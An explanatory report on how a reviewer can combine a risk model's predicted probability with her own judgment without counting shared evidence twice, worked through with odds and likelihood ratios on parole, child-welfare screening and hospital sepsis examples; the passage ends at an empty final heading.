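# Combining a model's predicted probability with a reviewer's own judgment without counting shared factors twice

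## How a shared factor gets counted twice

Many decisions about people start from a statistical model's estimate of a probability, such as the chance that a patient has a certain disease or that a prisoner will reoffend after release. A reviewer then reads the file and decides whether to accept the estimate or adjust it. The reviewer often has information the model lacks, but the file also contains most of what the model used. A reviewer who finds a long arrest record worrying may raise the probability because of it, although the model's estimate is already higher for that reason. This is double counting, in which the same evidence changes the probability twice, once through the model and once through the reviewer.

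Business forecasters had a name for the problem by the 1990s. *Adjustment of forecasts with model consistent expectations* (1996), which used cost forecasts for offshore oil facilities, warned that many casual adjustments of statistical forecasts "may be prone to a double-counting bias". Franses and de Bruijn (2016) treat a published economic forecast as the sum of a model's output and an expert's addition. They point out that unless the two are independent, the expert is adding something the model's forecast already contains. Parole is a good worked example because American parole boards have used risk assessments since the 1920s and prisoners have gone to court over double counting.

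### The parole case

In this invented case, a man applies for parole. Of all prisoners who come before the board, 10% would be arrested for a new violent offence within two years of release; this is the base rate. The board's model uses three inputs (his age, his number of earlier arrests and his most serious past offence) and gives a 20% chance of such an arrest. This is the model probability, the chance of the outcome given only these inputs. The board refuses release if the chance is above 45%. The man's file also contains a record of poor conduct in prison and a verified threat he made last week.

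A "chance of rearrest" depends on which arrests are counted. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) reports that 58% of the people Pennsylvania paroled after their first hearing were arrested for any new offence within two years. That figure would be useless as a starting point for violent arrests alone. A risk level is also not a probability. One federal pretrial tool sorts defendants into levels 1 to 5, and fewer than 20% of those at level 5 go on to face a new charge, according to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer for general readers. A judge could easily take level 5 to mean a chance of 80% or more.

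Updating a probability is easiest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. To go back, divide the odds by one plus the odds. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence changes a probability, then becomes a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

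The likelihood ratio is how many times as common a fact is when the outcome occurs as when it does not. The base rate of 10% is odds of 0.11, and the man's inputs raised his odds to 0.25, so their joint likelihood ratio is 2.25. Suppose most of this comes from his arrests, because a record like his is twice as common among prisoners who are later arrested for violence as among the rest. His age and past offence then account for the remaining factor of 1.125.

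Suppose that, among men with the same inputs, a verified threat turns up in 6% of those who go on to a violent arrest and in 3% of those who do not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the threat raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.5 and the probability from 20% to 33%. The counts give the same result. Of 1,000 men with his inputs, 200 will have a violent arrest, and 12 of them have made a threat. Of the 800 who will not, 24 have made a threat. So 12 of the 36 men who have made a threat, or a third, will have a violent arrest.

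Whether 33% is enough to keep him in prison depends on what the board stands to lose either way. Let *a* be the cost of refusing a man who would have had no violent arrest, and *b* the cost of releasing a man who goes on to have one. If the probability of a violent arrest is *p*, refusal has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a* and release an expected cost of *pb*. Refusal is the cheaper choice when *p* is above

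*t* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

This is the decision threshold. A threshold of 45% means that *a* and *b* are in the ratio 9 to 11, so the board regards a mistaken release as somewhat worse than a mistaken refusal. In odds, the threshold is *a*/*b*, or 0.82. If *a* is 9 and *b* is 11, releasing the man at a probability of 33% has an expected loss of 3.7, and refusing him has an expected loss of 6, so the board should release him.

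All this assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) explain that a group with an X% probability of arrest should have an arrest rate of X%. Their model of New York releases largely met this standard, both for any arrest and for violent felony arrests. If half of the men whom a model puts at 20% went on to a violent arrest, comparing 20% with 45% would mislead the board every time. Millard (2025) compares decision curves and cost curves, two standard methods for judging a model by the decisions it leads to, and finds that both assume calibrated scores.

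### The second count

Suppose the reviewer has correctly calculated a probability of 33% and then rereads the file. The arrests look bad to her, and she knows that such a record is twice as common among men who are later arrested for violence as among men who are not, so she doubles the odds.

| Step | Odds multiplied by | Odds | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model probability | | 0.25 | −1.39 | 20% |
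| Verified threat | 2 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 33% |
| Earlier arrests, again | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |

The man is now above the threshold and stays in prison, although she has learned nothing since she reached 33%.

Her ratio of 2 is correct for prisoners in general. She has applied it to a man whom the model has already placed among others with the same record. All 1,000 men in the head count above have his number of earlier arrests, the 200 as well as the 800. Within that group the fact is equally common on both sides, its ratio is 1, and the odds stay where they were. What she needs is the conditional likelihood ratio, the likelihood ratio of a fact among cases that the model's inputs make alike. For an input this is always 1. New evidence is a fact for which it differs from 1, as it does for the threat. (The model may of course have given the arrests the wrong weight. That is a fault in the model,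 which shows up in the outcomes of many cases and not in one man's file.)

Two facts are conditionally independent if, among people with the same outcome, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. A reviewer may multiply the two facts' separate likelihood ratios only when this condition holds. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A single flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two conditionally independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the AI reads the same X-ray as the doctor and merely repeats her finding, the second flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%, but a doctor who multiplied anyway would put it at 83.1%.

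Her mistake is usually called correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent although they share evidence. Amin and colleagues show that, because of this mistake, a doctor can decide worse with an informative recommendation than without it. She gains the information that the recommendation adds to her own, but she combines the two badly, and when they share a lot of evidence the resulting loss can be larger than the gain. A doctor who combined them correctly could never lose by having the recommendation, because she could ignore it if it was useless. The result is a theorem about an idealised doctor who completely ignores the overlap in evidence, and how far real people do this is a question for experiments.

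Counting the arrests a second time always adds 0.69 to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) in the table, whatever the starting point, because multiplying the odds means adding to their logarithm. In percentage points, the error varies. The second count raises a man's estimate from 2% to 4%, or from 90% to 95%, but from 33% to 50%. The error is largest in the middle of the range, where this board has its threshold.

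Pennsylvania's parole board routinely flagged prisoners serving time for a violent crime because it considered them a particular danger to the public. Berk and colleagues, who built the board's forecasts, had found that the current offence does not help to predict new arrests once other readily available information is used. In this report's terms, its conditional likelihood ratio is close to 1. The board had not fully accepted this finding when the forecasts were introduced, and it paroled 52% of prisoners with a violent conviction offence, compared with 62% of the others. Those figures do not prove double counting, since the two groups differ in other ways and Berk thinks the gap is probably overstated. But a member who saw the forecast and then marked a prisoner down for the current offence would have been double counting.

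The error can also favour the prisoner. Another applicant is a man of 60, whom the model puts at 50% after allowing for his age. The reviewer thinks that men of 60 rarely commit violent crimes and halves the odds, from 1 to 0.5. His probability drops to 33% and he goes free, though again the reviewer has learned nothing new about him. A reviewer can even make both mistakes in one case, doubling the odds for the arrests and halving them for age, and end up back at the model's probability. Her final number would then be right by luck, so a sensible-looking number is weak evidence that she has avoided double counting.

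Using a fact twice is not always wrong. New York's board may lawfully weigh aims other than risk, as Laqueur and Copus acknowledge, and retribution is one of them. If a member votes against release because the past offence was so grave that the man deserves more time, her reason does not depend on the predicted probability. She makes an error only if she reports a higher chance of a new arrest for that reason.

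### Double counting in court

The United States Parole Commission used to set a prisoner's expected time in custody using a table that combined the severity of the offence with a "salient factor score". Beck and Hoffman describe the score in *Reliability in Guideline Application* as an actuarial risk assessment device. According to the opinion in *U.S. v. Salerno*, its purpose was to predict whether the prisoner would commit a new crime within two years of release. The Commission could depart from the table for good cause, and prisoners complained that it justified departures by citing factors the table had already taken into account.

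The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the principle in *Roy Harris v. Robert L. Martin* (1986). The judges reasoned that since the guidelines exist to list the factors that matter, it would be "irrational and arbitrary" to use those same factors to go outside them. Harris still lost. The disputed factor was the severity of his offence, not his risk score. His severity category covered anything over 50 grams of pure heroin, and he had dealt in 339 grams, so the court let the Commission count the excess.

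In *Duckett v. US Parole Com'n* (1992), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, Duckett's points indicated parole, but the commissioners refused it because his "prior record and misconduct record" made him a serious risk. The judge agreed that counting these records twice would be improper, but found that the Commission had not done so, partly because the scoring grid gave at most one point in total for violence, weapons and drug trafficking.

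Both rulings rest on details that a coarse category leaves out. This is a reasonable place to look for new evidence, but those details may not be evidence of anything. Duckett's further convictions change the probability only if, among men with the same score, those with several such convictions reoffend more often than those with one, and the judge asked for no figures on that. The law is also less settled than these two cases suggest. In *Terry Hedin v. Charles Daniels* (2010), another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, noted that it had still not definitively decided whether the Commission may double count.

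### Ignoring what is new

A reviewer worried about double counting can make the opposite error. She sees the threat, assumes the model has already accounted for it, and leaves the probability at 20%. That reasoning would justify making no further adjustment for the arrests, but it doesn't justify ignoring the threat, which the man made last week and which none of the three inputs records. Amin and colleagues describe both errors in their account of a doctor with an AI adviser. The doctor may add in test results that the system has already used, or she may trust the system too much and discount what she alone knows about the patient.

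In the parole case, this second error is harmless because 20% and 33% are both below the threshold. But if the model's prediction were 30%, the same threat would raise the probability to 46%, and a reviewer who ignored it would release someone who should stay in prison under the board's rule.

Good calibration doesn't justify ignoring the threat, because a well-calibrated model can still leave out relevant information. Of the 1,000 men with identical inputs, the 36 who have made a threat have a 33% chance of a violent arrest and the other 964 have a 19.5% chance, which averages to 20% across the group. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated even though it doesn't take threats into account. (A model that gave every prisoner the base rate of 10% would be calibrated too.) In medicine, a patient's file often contains much that the model lacks, because algorithms typically use only the structured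 data in the electronic record, as *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) observes.

Advice on how readily to adjust leans towards restraint, with an exception for facts like the threat. *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter in the OTexts forecasting textbook, recommends changing a statistical forecast only when the forecaster has important information that the model does not include. Helmus (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism*, is much stricter. She opposes professional overrides of risk scales in all circumstances, and would let outside factors influence the overall conclusion "some but not a lot", partly because they tend to correlate with factors already in the scale. The prisoner's poor conduct may be one such factor. But she allows for "the truly exceptional case", and her first example, a person who tells the evaluator that he plans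 to reoffend, is close to a verified threat.

### What the reviewer can supply

The calculation above requires the reviewer to identify the threat as a separate fact and assign it a conditional likelihood ratio. If she can, she multiplies as already shown, and the hard part is finding a defensible ratio.

Often she can give only an overall probability. Suppose she reads the whole file and says 40%, but can't say how much of that is due to the threat. The right way to combine her 40% with the model's 20% depends on how she reached it. If she merely reread the inputs, less accurately than the model did, the answer is 20%. If she correctly weighed the inputs and the threat together, it is 40%. If she started from the base rate and used only evidence that is conditionally independent of the inputs, that evidence multiplied the odds by 6, from 0.11 to 0.67. Multiplying the model's odds of 0.25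 by 6 gives 1.5, or 60%. Any formula for pooling the two probabilities (combining them into one) therefore needs some assumption about the evidence they share.

Other reviewers give no number. They say that the case worries them, or they vote to refuse. The board then has no number to multiply, and guessing that "worried" means 60% would only hide that. How much the worry should change the estimate depends on how often a violent arrest followed when the same reviewer was worried about past cases with a similar model probability. A board that has kept no record of those worries cannot know this.

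## Working out what the model has already used

The parole board's model has three inputs, so a reviewer can check the man's file against them in a minute. Most models in use are harder to check this way. The child-protection score described below draws on hundreds of entries in county databases, and most people who work with it know little about which ones. Before a reviewer adjusts a score like this, she has to find out what event it predicts, and then how each fact in front of her relates to the model's inputs.

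### What the number is a probability of

Models often predict something slightly different from the event the reviewer cares about. The board worries about violence, but its model predicts arrests for violence. The Appeal points out that many crimes never lead to an arrest and that police arrest people who have committed no crime, so the chance of an arrest depends on policing as well as on the man. If he plans to live in a heavily policed neighbourhood, he is more likely to be arrested, but his chance of hurting someone may not change. If so, his address is new evidence about whether he will be arrested but not about whether he will be violent.

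One number can also stand for several outcomes. Since 2016, screeners on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when deciding which reports to investigate. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) explain in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that the first version combined two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would go into foster care within two years if it did. Each produced a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the higher of the two. If the report concerned several children, she saw only the highest score among them. She therefore couldn't tell from a 17 which event was likely, or for which child, so she could hardly judge whether a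 fact about the youngest child had any bearing on the score.

The model's time span can also be wrong for the decision. The Allegheny score covers the next two years, while the screeners mostly want to know whether a child is safe now. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, found that some screeners thought the long horizon had no place in their job, while others thought it a useful complement but were unsure how to factor it in. A call saying that a toddler is alone in the house tonight is urgent whatever the two-year score. The Appeal mentions a cruder mismatch, in which people judge whether a defendant will reoffend by using a tool built to predict whether he will return to court.

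The population is the set of cases the model learned from. If the board's model learned from men whom earlier boards released, its 20% estimate for the kind of man they almost never released is an extrapolation. The date limits which facts the model could have used, since a score calculated in March can't reflect a threat made in April. Inputs can also change between versions. In 2018 Allegheny County added broad types of allegation to its score and removed public welfare records, so a screener who learned the inputs in 2017 and never checked again would be wrong about both.

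Finally, a model can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for cases like this one. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 men a 20% chance of being arrested for a violent crime. Of the 900 men under 50, 189 are arrested for one, as are 11 of the 100 older men. The total of 200 matches the model's prediction, but the right starting point for an older man is 11%. The board's statistician should make that correction once, for every older man, before a reviewer opens any file. If reviewers make it by intuition, some will forget it and others will apply it twice.

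### Sorting the file

Once the reviewer knows what the number refers to, she can sort the facts into five groups. The last two examples are additions to the parole case.

| Kind of fact | Example | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| An input | His earlier arrests | Leaves the probability alone |
| A stand-in for an input | Poor conduct in prison | Moves the probability little or not at all |
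| Absent from the model and unrelated to its inputs | The verified threat | Updates the probability |
| An input recorded wrongly | Arrests that belong to another man | Corrects the entry and reruns the model |
| A fact about costs or about what he deserves | A daughter who will go into foster care if he stays in prison | Leaves the probability alone and reconsiders the threshold |

The board's model does not use prison conduct, but a bad conduct record may still overlap with factors the model does use. Suppose that young men with long arrest records break more prison rules than older men with short ones. Bad conduct then predicts later violence partly because it is associated with youth and arrests, and the model has already raised this man's probability for both. Conduct adds new evidence only if, among men of the same age with the same arrest record, those who behaved badly in prison are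 more often violent after release. The difference may be small, and only data on such men can show whether it is.

Removing an input from a model doesn't necessarily remove its influence. A caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that a family on welfare would score higher than a comparable family with private insurance, although the county had by then dropped welfare records from the score. According to the county's documentation, for 45% of families, receiving benefits also went with a lower score than similar families got without them. But one supervisor pointed out that other inputs to the score might be more common among families on welfare. Mental-health and criminal records are likely candidates. A screener who adjusts upward for poverty because the score no longer includes welfare records could then be counting those other records twice.

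A rough test is to ask whether someone who had seen only the inputs could have guessed the fact. Anyone who knew the man's age and arrests might have guessed that he had been in trouble in prison. Nobody could have guessed that he would make a threat last week. (Passing this test isn't enough, of course. Nobody could guess his blood group either, and it has no bearing on violence.)

An input the model already uses can still add information if the model records it coarsely. Suppose the board's model lumps together everyone with six or more arrests, and this man has 19. Among men with the same recorded inputs, 15% of those who go on to a violent arrest have 15 or more arrests, compared with 10% of those who do not. The ratio is 1.5, which raises his probability from 20% to 27%. This doesn't count his arrests twice, because the model treated him as a typical member of the top band, and he has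 more arrests than most of them. Likewise, a man in that band with fewer than 15 arrests should drop slightly, to 19%. A reviewer is more likely to notice the man with 19 arrests than the man with six, and if she only adjusts upwards, her estimates for the band as a whole will be too high.

The Allegheny score records an allegation only by type, such as "Neglect" or "Caregiver Substance Abuse", so the details a caller gives are often information the score has not used. Cheng and colleagues watched a caseworker handle a report that a mother was not giving her daughter prescribed mental-health medicine. The score was so low that the default was not to investigate, but the caseworker decided to override that default because the allegation was serious and an earlier report had made a similar one. The model's inputs included the earlier report and the broad type of each allegation, but not the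 fact that both allegations concerned medicine.

Repeated reports are a harder case. They raise a family's score, and screeners discount them when they think separated parents are reporting each other out of spite. The motive is new information, because the model has only the number of reports. But the weight the model gives that number is based on all families, including those with feuding parents, so the score already includes part of the discount.

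Old convictions raise a similar problem. In a blog post on the Cheng study, the research lab GroupLens (2022) quotes a worker who said that somebody's prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If a model records only that a parent has a conviction, it leaves out the ten clean years since, and the worker may consider them. If it also records the date, the worker is disputing how much weight the model gives to old convictions, which can't be settled from one family's file.

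Some entries are wrong. Suppose half of the man's recorded arrests belong to someone else with the same name, and a record of the correct length is no more common among prisoners later arrested for violence than among the rest. His arrests then multiply the odds by 1 instead of 2. The model, rerun on the corrected record, gives 11%, and the threat raises that to 20%, compared with 33% before the correction. A reviewer who kept the model's old number and lowered it herself would have to guess how much of it came from the false entries. She would also leave the wrong number in the file for the next board.

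The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on this kind of correction in *State v. Loomis* (2016). According to The Appeal, the defendant objected that he could not challenge his risk score because the company kept its workings secret. The court found it sufficient that he could challenge the facts used to calculate the score and offer evidence that the scores were wrong in his case. But correcting a fact helps him little unless someone then recalculates the score.

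Kawakami and colleagues describe an Allegheny case in which the score seemed high mainly because the records wrongly included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The workers overrode the score. Removing the father and rerunning the model would have been cleaner, and staff sometimes did this to see how much one relative contributed to a score.

A screener shouldn't change a correct entry and rerun the model. One screener gave the example of a father who belongs on the report but hasn't seen his son for 12 years. The model's weight for parents comes from all parents on past reports, including absent ones. If she deletes this father, she gets the score for a family with no father on record, which is a different group. His absence is another detail that the coding leaves out, so she should keep the score and treat the absence as evidence.

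Facts about the harm from a wrong decision change the threshold. The daughter in the table raises *a*, the harm of refusing release to a man who would have had no violent arrest. If *a* goes from 9 to 11 while *b* stays at 11, the threshold rises from 45% to 50%. A man whose estimated risk is 46% is then released, although that estimate has not changed.

People can easily mistake such a fact for an error in the score. Cheng and colleagues observed a referral with a score of 20, the maximum, for a family with many earlier reports. The caseworker wanted to close it because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would be of no use. The family's history could well justify the high score anyway, but the researchers say that the tool "over-scored" the referral. A screener who remembers the case as a scoring error may discount the score of the next family with a similar history, whose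 child is still at home.

### When one fact answers two questions

The daughter might also be relevant to the risk, if fathers who go home to their children reoffend less often. The board would then be right to consider her twice, once in estimating how likely a violent arrest is and once in judging how bad each kind of mistake would be.

A criminal record often does the same. Nearly every model of reoffending uses it, and many people also think that a man who commits a crime after several convictions is more to blame than a first offender, because he had been warned. To check whether the record worries her as a sign of risk or as a matter of blame, a board member can imagine that the man will certainly never offend again. If the record still seems a reason to keep him in prison, her reason is that he deserves it. If it no longer does, she was worried about risk, which the model's prediction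 already includes.

Where the law lets the board weigh desert, it belongs in the threshold. A member who thinks this man deserves more time will regard a mistaken refusal as less serious, and might set *a* at 5 instead of 9. That lowers the threshold to 31%. His probability of 33% is now above it, so she votes to refuse him. She would have reached the same decision by doubling his odds because of his arrests, but this way anyone who reads her reasons can see that they rest on blame and can dispute them. They might ask, for instance, whether the judge had already lengthened his sentence because of his record. If so, she has counted the record twice toward desert, which is a separate mistake from recounting a factor the model has already used.

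Allegheny County uses a child's age in two places. The score is higher when the alleged victim is younger, and a separate rule automatically sends high-risk reports about children under three for investigation. The rule makes sense if it exists because injuries can harm such young children so badly, but it counts age twice if it exists because young children are mistreated more often, which the score already takes into account.

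### What the Allegheny screeners knew

Reviewers need to know the model's inputs to sort facts this way. Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine of the county's call screeners and four supervisors. The county publishes documentation on the tool but tells its own staff little, for fear that they would tailor their entries to get the score they wanted. The staff had worked out a good deal about the tool, partly by betting on what score a family would get, and several of their beliefs were right, though not all.

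| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Many earlier reports raise the score | They did raise it |
| The allegation has little or no effect | Its broad type had counted since 2018 |
| Use of public services raises the score | Substance-abuse records raised it slightly, records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and welfare records no longer counted |
| More people on the report raise the score | More parents, alleged perpetrators or victims raised it, but more children lowered it |
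| Younger alleged victims raise the score | Largely true |

A screener who thinks the model doesn't use the allegation will give it full weight in her own judgment, and so count the type of allegation twice. One screener told the researchers that the model didn't use allegations, then added allegations of neglect and substance abuse to a case, reran it, and saw the score go up. A screener who thinks a large number of children has inflated a score may mark it down, although the model has already lowered the score because of the number of children.

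Another worker, who believed that the type of allegation did affect the score, was wary of entering too many allegations in case they raised it unfairly. Data entry is the worst place to make an adjustment, because the score is then based on incomplete information and the supervisor who reads it can't tell.

In one case from Cheng and colleagues' study, a friend had reported a single mother of four for using drugs and neglecting her children. The model's score was 11, in the middle of the range. The caseworker recommended an investigation because of the combination of the drug allegation, the presence of young children, an earlier report about truancy, and worries about the children's teeth. The model had already used the children's ages, the earlier report, and the type of drug allegation. Only the worries about the teeth, and any details the friend gave about the drug use beyond that type,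 seem to be new information.

The caseworker also said that one or two of these factors alone would not have been enough. That could be a sound reason to depart from the score if the model adds up risk factors separately and the combination is worse than the sum. But a screener who doesn't know the inputs can't know how the model combines them either. (Whether the screeners' overrides turned out to be right is a separate question, which depends on what happened to the children.)

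Four caseworkers and one supervisor told the researchers that they did not treat the score as a baseline. Others called it extra information. Allegheny County DHS (2024) similarly writes that screeners may use the score as part of a "holistic consideration of risk", alongside other information about the referral. But much of this other information comes from the same county records as the score. A screener who forms an opinion from a family's history and then adds the score to it has counted the history twice. She avoids this only if she starts from the score and adds what the caller told her.

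One of the workers wanted to see the top three factors that influenced each score. That would help, but it could also mislead, because the score uses other factors too. To avoid double counting, a screener needs the full list of inputs and a description of how the tool codes each one. The weights matter less, because the screener makes no second adjustment for an input, whatever its weight.

### Models trained on clinicians' suspicions

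A reviewer who knows all of the model's inputs can still count a factor twice, because some inputs may reflect the reviewer's own judgment. When a doctor suspects a heart attack, she orders a test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. A model that uses test orders as inputs may raise its estimate of the patient's risk before the result is back. If the doctor takes the higher estimate as support for her suspicion, she is counting the suspicion twice.

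Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how much such traces can predict. They trained models on 42.9 million stays at American hospitals, using only the first day's billing records and basic facts about the patient and the admission. The bills list the tests and drugs a patient received, but not test results or vital signs. The researchers judged the models by AUC, the chance that a patient who had the outcome got a higher score than one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For death in hospital, the billing model reached 0.89, against 0.95 for a published model that used full medical records. The figures were 0.71 and 0.77 for readmission within 30 days, and 0.82 and 0.86 for a long stay.

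The comparison is loose because the published model was tuned to two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data, while the billing model often had much less. Nor does the comparison prove that models with full records rely on doctors' decisions. A patient's condition affects both what doctors order and what the laboratory finds, so a model could reach a similar AUC using either. But a high AUC doesn't guarantee that a model has detected anything the doctor has missed.

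Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how a model that uses test orders as inputs could confuse a doctor. She orders a test for a dangerous condition, the result is normal, and she rules the condition out. The model still gives a high risk because she ordered the test. If she doesn't know that, she may start looking for the condition she has just ruled out.

Three years later, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined a widely used model sold by the medical-records company Epic. Every 20 minutes, it scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the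 formal criteria for sepsis. In most sepsis cases, however, doctors had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test by then. With only the scores from before any such order, the AUC was 0.47, no better than guessing. An alert at that stage meant a 5% chance of sepsis, about the same as for all patients, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

Some of this drop occurs because any model has less data early in a stay. To allow for that, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the last two tests, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the Epic model's fall may therefore have nothing to do with its use of orders. The study also covers only one medical centre. The practical point still holds, whichever cause matters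 more. A model can look strong when researchers test it on data from after the doctor became suspicious, without giving doctors the help they need, as co-author Donna Tjandra explains in University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

For the doctor at the bedside, the timing of the orders is therefore as important as the list of inputs. If a score was already high before anyone ordered anything, the orders didn't affect it, and she can treat it as separate evidence, however strong or weak that evidence is. If it jumped an hour after she ordered a blood culture, the rise may only reflect her own opinion. If her examination had put the chance of sepsis at 20% and nothing has changed since except the order, the chance is still 20%. But the order is only a crude record of what she thought. She would have placed the same one whether she was mildly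 uneasy or nearly certain, so the model still lacks information about how worried she was.

Developers could avoid the problem by building a model only on patients who have had a blood culture. Every patient would then have the order, so it could not raise anyone's score. But the probability would apply only to patients whom a doctor already suspects of having an infection, so the suspicion that led her to order the culture would not be a reason to raise it again.

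Human judgment can also affect the outcome a model predicts. The first Allegheny tool predicted new reports and foster-care placements, both of which depend on people's decisions. The Appeal makes a related point about arrests, which models of reoffending use both as an input and as the outcome. If police are quicker to arrest a man they have arrested before, the model has learned this from past cases. A parole reviewer who raises the chance of arrest because the local police know the man may be counting that factor twice.

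### When nobody can list the inputs

An image model takes in every pixel of a scan, and a language model may take in a whole case file, but neither comes with a list of the facts behind its answer. The reviewer can at least find out what material the model received. A model given only a chest scan can't have used what the patient said this morning about her symptoms, except so far as the illness behind them shows up in the scan. A language model given the entire parole file could have used anything in it, including the threat. The reviewer should start by assuming that the whole file is an input, so only what came from elsewhere, such as the man's answers at the hearing, could be new evidence.

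This assumption protects her against double counting, but if the model gave the threat no weight and she doesn't adjust for it either, the threat is left out of the final estimate. She can check by removing the threat from the file and running the model again. If the probability falls, the model was using the threat. If it stays the same, she can't be sure the model ignored the threat, because another page may mention or imply it.

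Changes between runs can also be noise. An Allegheny supervisor saw a family's score go from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the entries. A language model's answers can vary between runs on the same file, so a reviewer should run each version of the file several times and compare the averages. Asking the language model which facts it relied on is easier, but its reply is also generated text, so the reviewer would still have to remove those facts and rerun the model to check.

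McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, design advice around how people respond to it, which requires no list of shared facts. Their mathematical model separates the algorithm's information from the person's and allows any degree of overlap between them. In their online hiring experiment, people did best with an algorithm built on the assumption that they follow advice only when they are unsure. They did better than people alone and better than any algorithm alone. The method is useful to system designers, but it doesn't show a reviewer how far to move from the number she has been given.

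Sometimes a reviewer can't tell how much the model's evidence overlaps with her own, but its disagreement with her is still useful. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues imagine a doctor who has studied a CT scan of the arteries in a patient's lungs and rates him low-risk, while a model given the same scan rates him high-risk. Either the model has misread the image or the doctor has missed something, for instance by mistaking a spot in an artery for one in the airways, so it makes sense for the doctor to look at the scan again.

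With enough past cases, the reviewer doesn't need to know the model's inputs. She can compare cases that the model gave about the same probability and check whether the outcome was more common in those with a certain fact than in those without it. If it was, the model either lacks the fact or gives it too little weight, and the probability should be higher for cases with that fact.

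## Updating the model's probability on new evidence

After sorting the file, the reviewer has two facts that might move the man's probability away from 20%: the verified threat and his poor conduct in prison. She should treat both in the same way:

odds after the new fact = model's odds × likelihood ratio of the fact among people with the same inputs

### Deriving the rule

Let V stand for a violent arrest within two years, X for the man's inputs and E for the new fact. P(V | X) is the probability of V given X. Among people with inputs X, Bayes' theorem gives

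P(V | X, E) = P(V | X) × P(E | V, X) / P(E | X)

and, for no violent arrest,

P(not V | X, E) = P(not V | X) × P(E | not V, X) / P(E | X)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E | X), so nobody needs to know how common the fact is overall:

P(V | X, E) / P(not V | X, E) = [P(V | X) / P(not V | X)] × [P(E | V, X) / P(E | not V, X)]

The first bracket is the model's odds, if the model's probability is correct for people with these inputs. The second bracket is the conditional likelihood ratio. X appears in every term, and a reviewer who drops it from the second bracket counts shared factors twice.

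The calculation can also start from the reviewer's opinion and treat the model's output as the new fact. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, write it this way for radiologists who read chest X-rays with help from an AI system:

log-odds with the AI = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction, given what the radiologist saw) + *d* × log-odds from what she saw

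When *b* and *d* are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. A radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to her own reading if *b* is smaller than *d*, and too much if *b* is larger. If she leaves out the words "given what the radiologist saw", she makes an error called signal dependence neglect, even if both weights are 1. A reviewer can start from the model's probability or from her own judgment and reach the same final probability. The parole reviewer will find it easier to start from the model, because she can list its three inputs. If she started from her own judgment, she would have to work out how surprising a score of 20% is, given everything she has noticed in the file.

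### Poor conduct in prison

Suppose the board has records on 10,000 past prisoners and the model gives only two scores. The model gave 4,000 men a score of 20%, and 800 of them were arrested for a violent crime. It gave the other 6,000 a score of 3.3%, and 200 of them were arrested for a violent crime.

| Model probability | Poor conduct among men with a violent arrest | Poor conduct among the rest | Likelihood ratio |
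|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 480 of 800 (60%) | 1,600 of 3,200 (50%) | 1.2 |
| 3.3% | 24 of 200 (12%) | 580 of 5,800 (10%) | 1.2 |
| Everyone | 504 of 1,000 (50%) | 2,180 of 9,000 (24%) | 2.08 |

Across all prisoners, poor conduct is about twice as common among those who later commit violence as among those who don't. Most of that difference arises because the two groups have different mixes of scores. Men with a score of 20% have poor conduct far more often than men with a score of 3.3%, and they make up 80% of the violent group but only 36% of the rest. Among men with the same score, poor conduct is only 1.2 times as common in the violent group.

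The man in the parole case starts at 20%, so his odds rise from 0.25 to 0.3 and his probability rises to 23%. The counts give the same figure, since 480 of the 2,080 badly behaved men in his band had a violent arrest. A reviewer who uses the overall ratio gets 34%. Both figures are below the board's threshold of 45%, but she then considers the threat, which has a ratio of 2. If threats and poor conduct are independent among men with the same score and outcome, she doubles the odds again.

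| Ratio for poor conduct | After conduct | After conduct and threat | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, from men with the same score | 23% | 37.5% | Release |
| 2.08, from all prisoners | 34% | 51% | Refuse |

The rule also applies to men with no record of poor conduct. In the upper band, 320 of the 1,920 such men were arrested for a violent offense, so the reviewer should lower the probability for a man in this group to 17%.

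### When the score can stand in for the inputs

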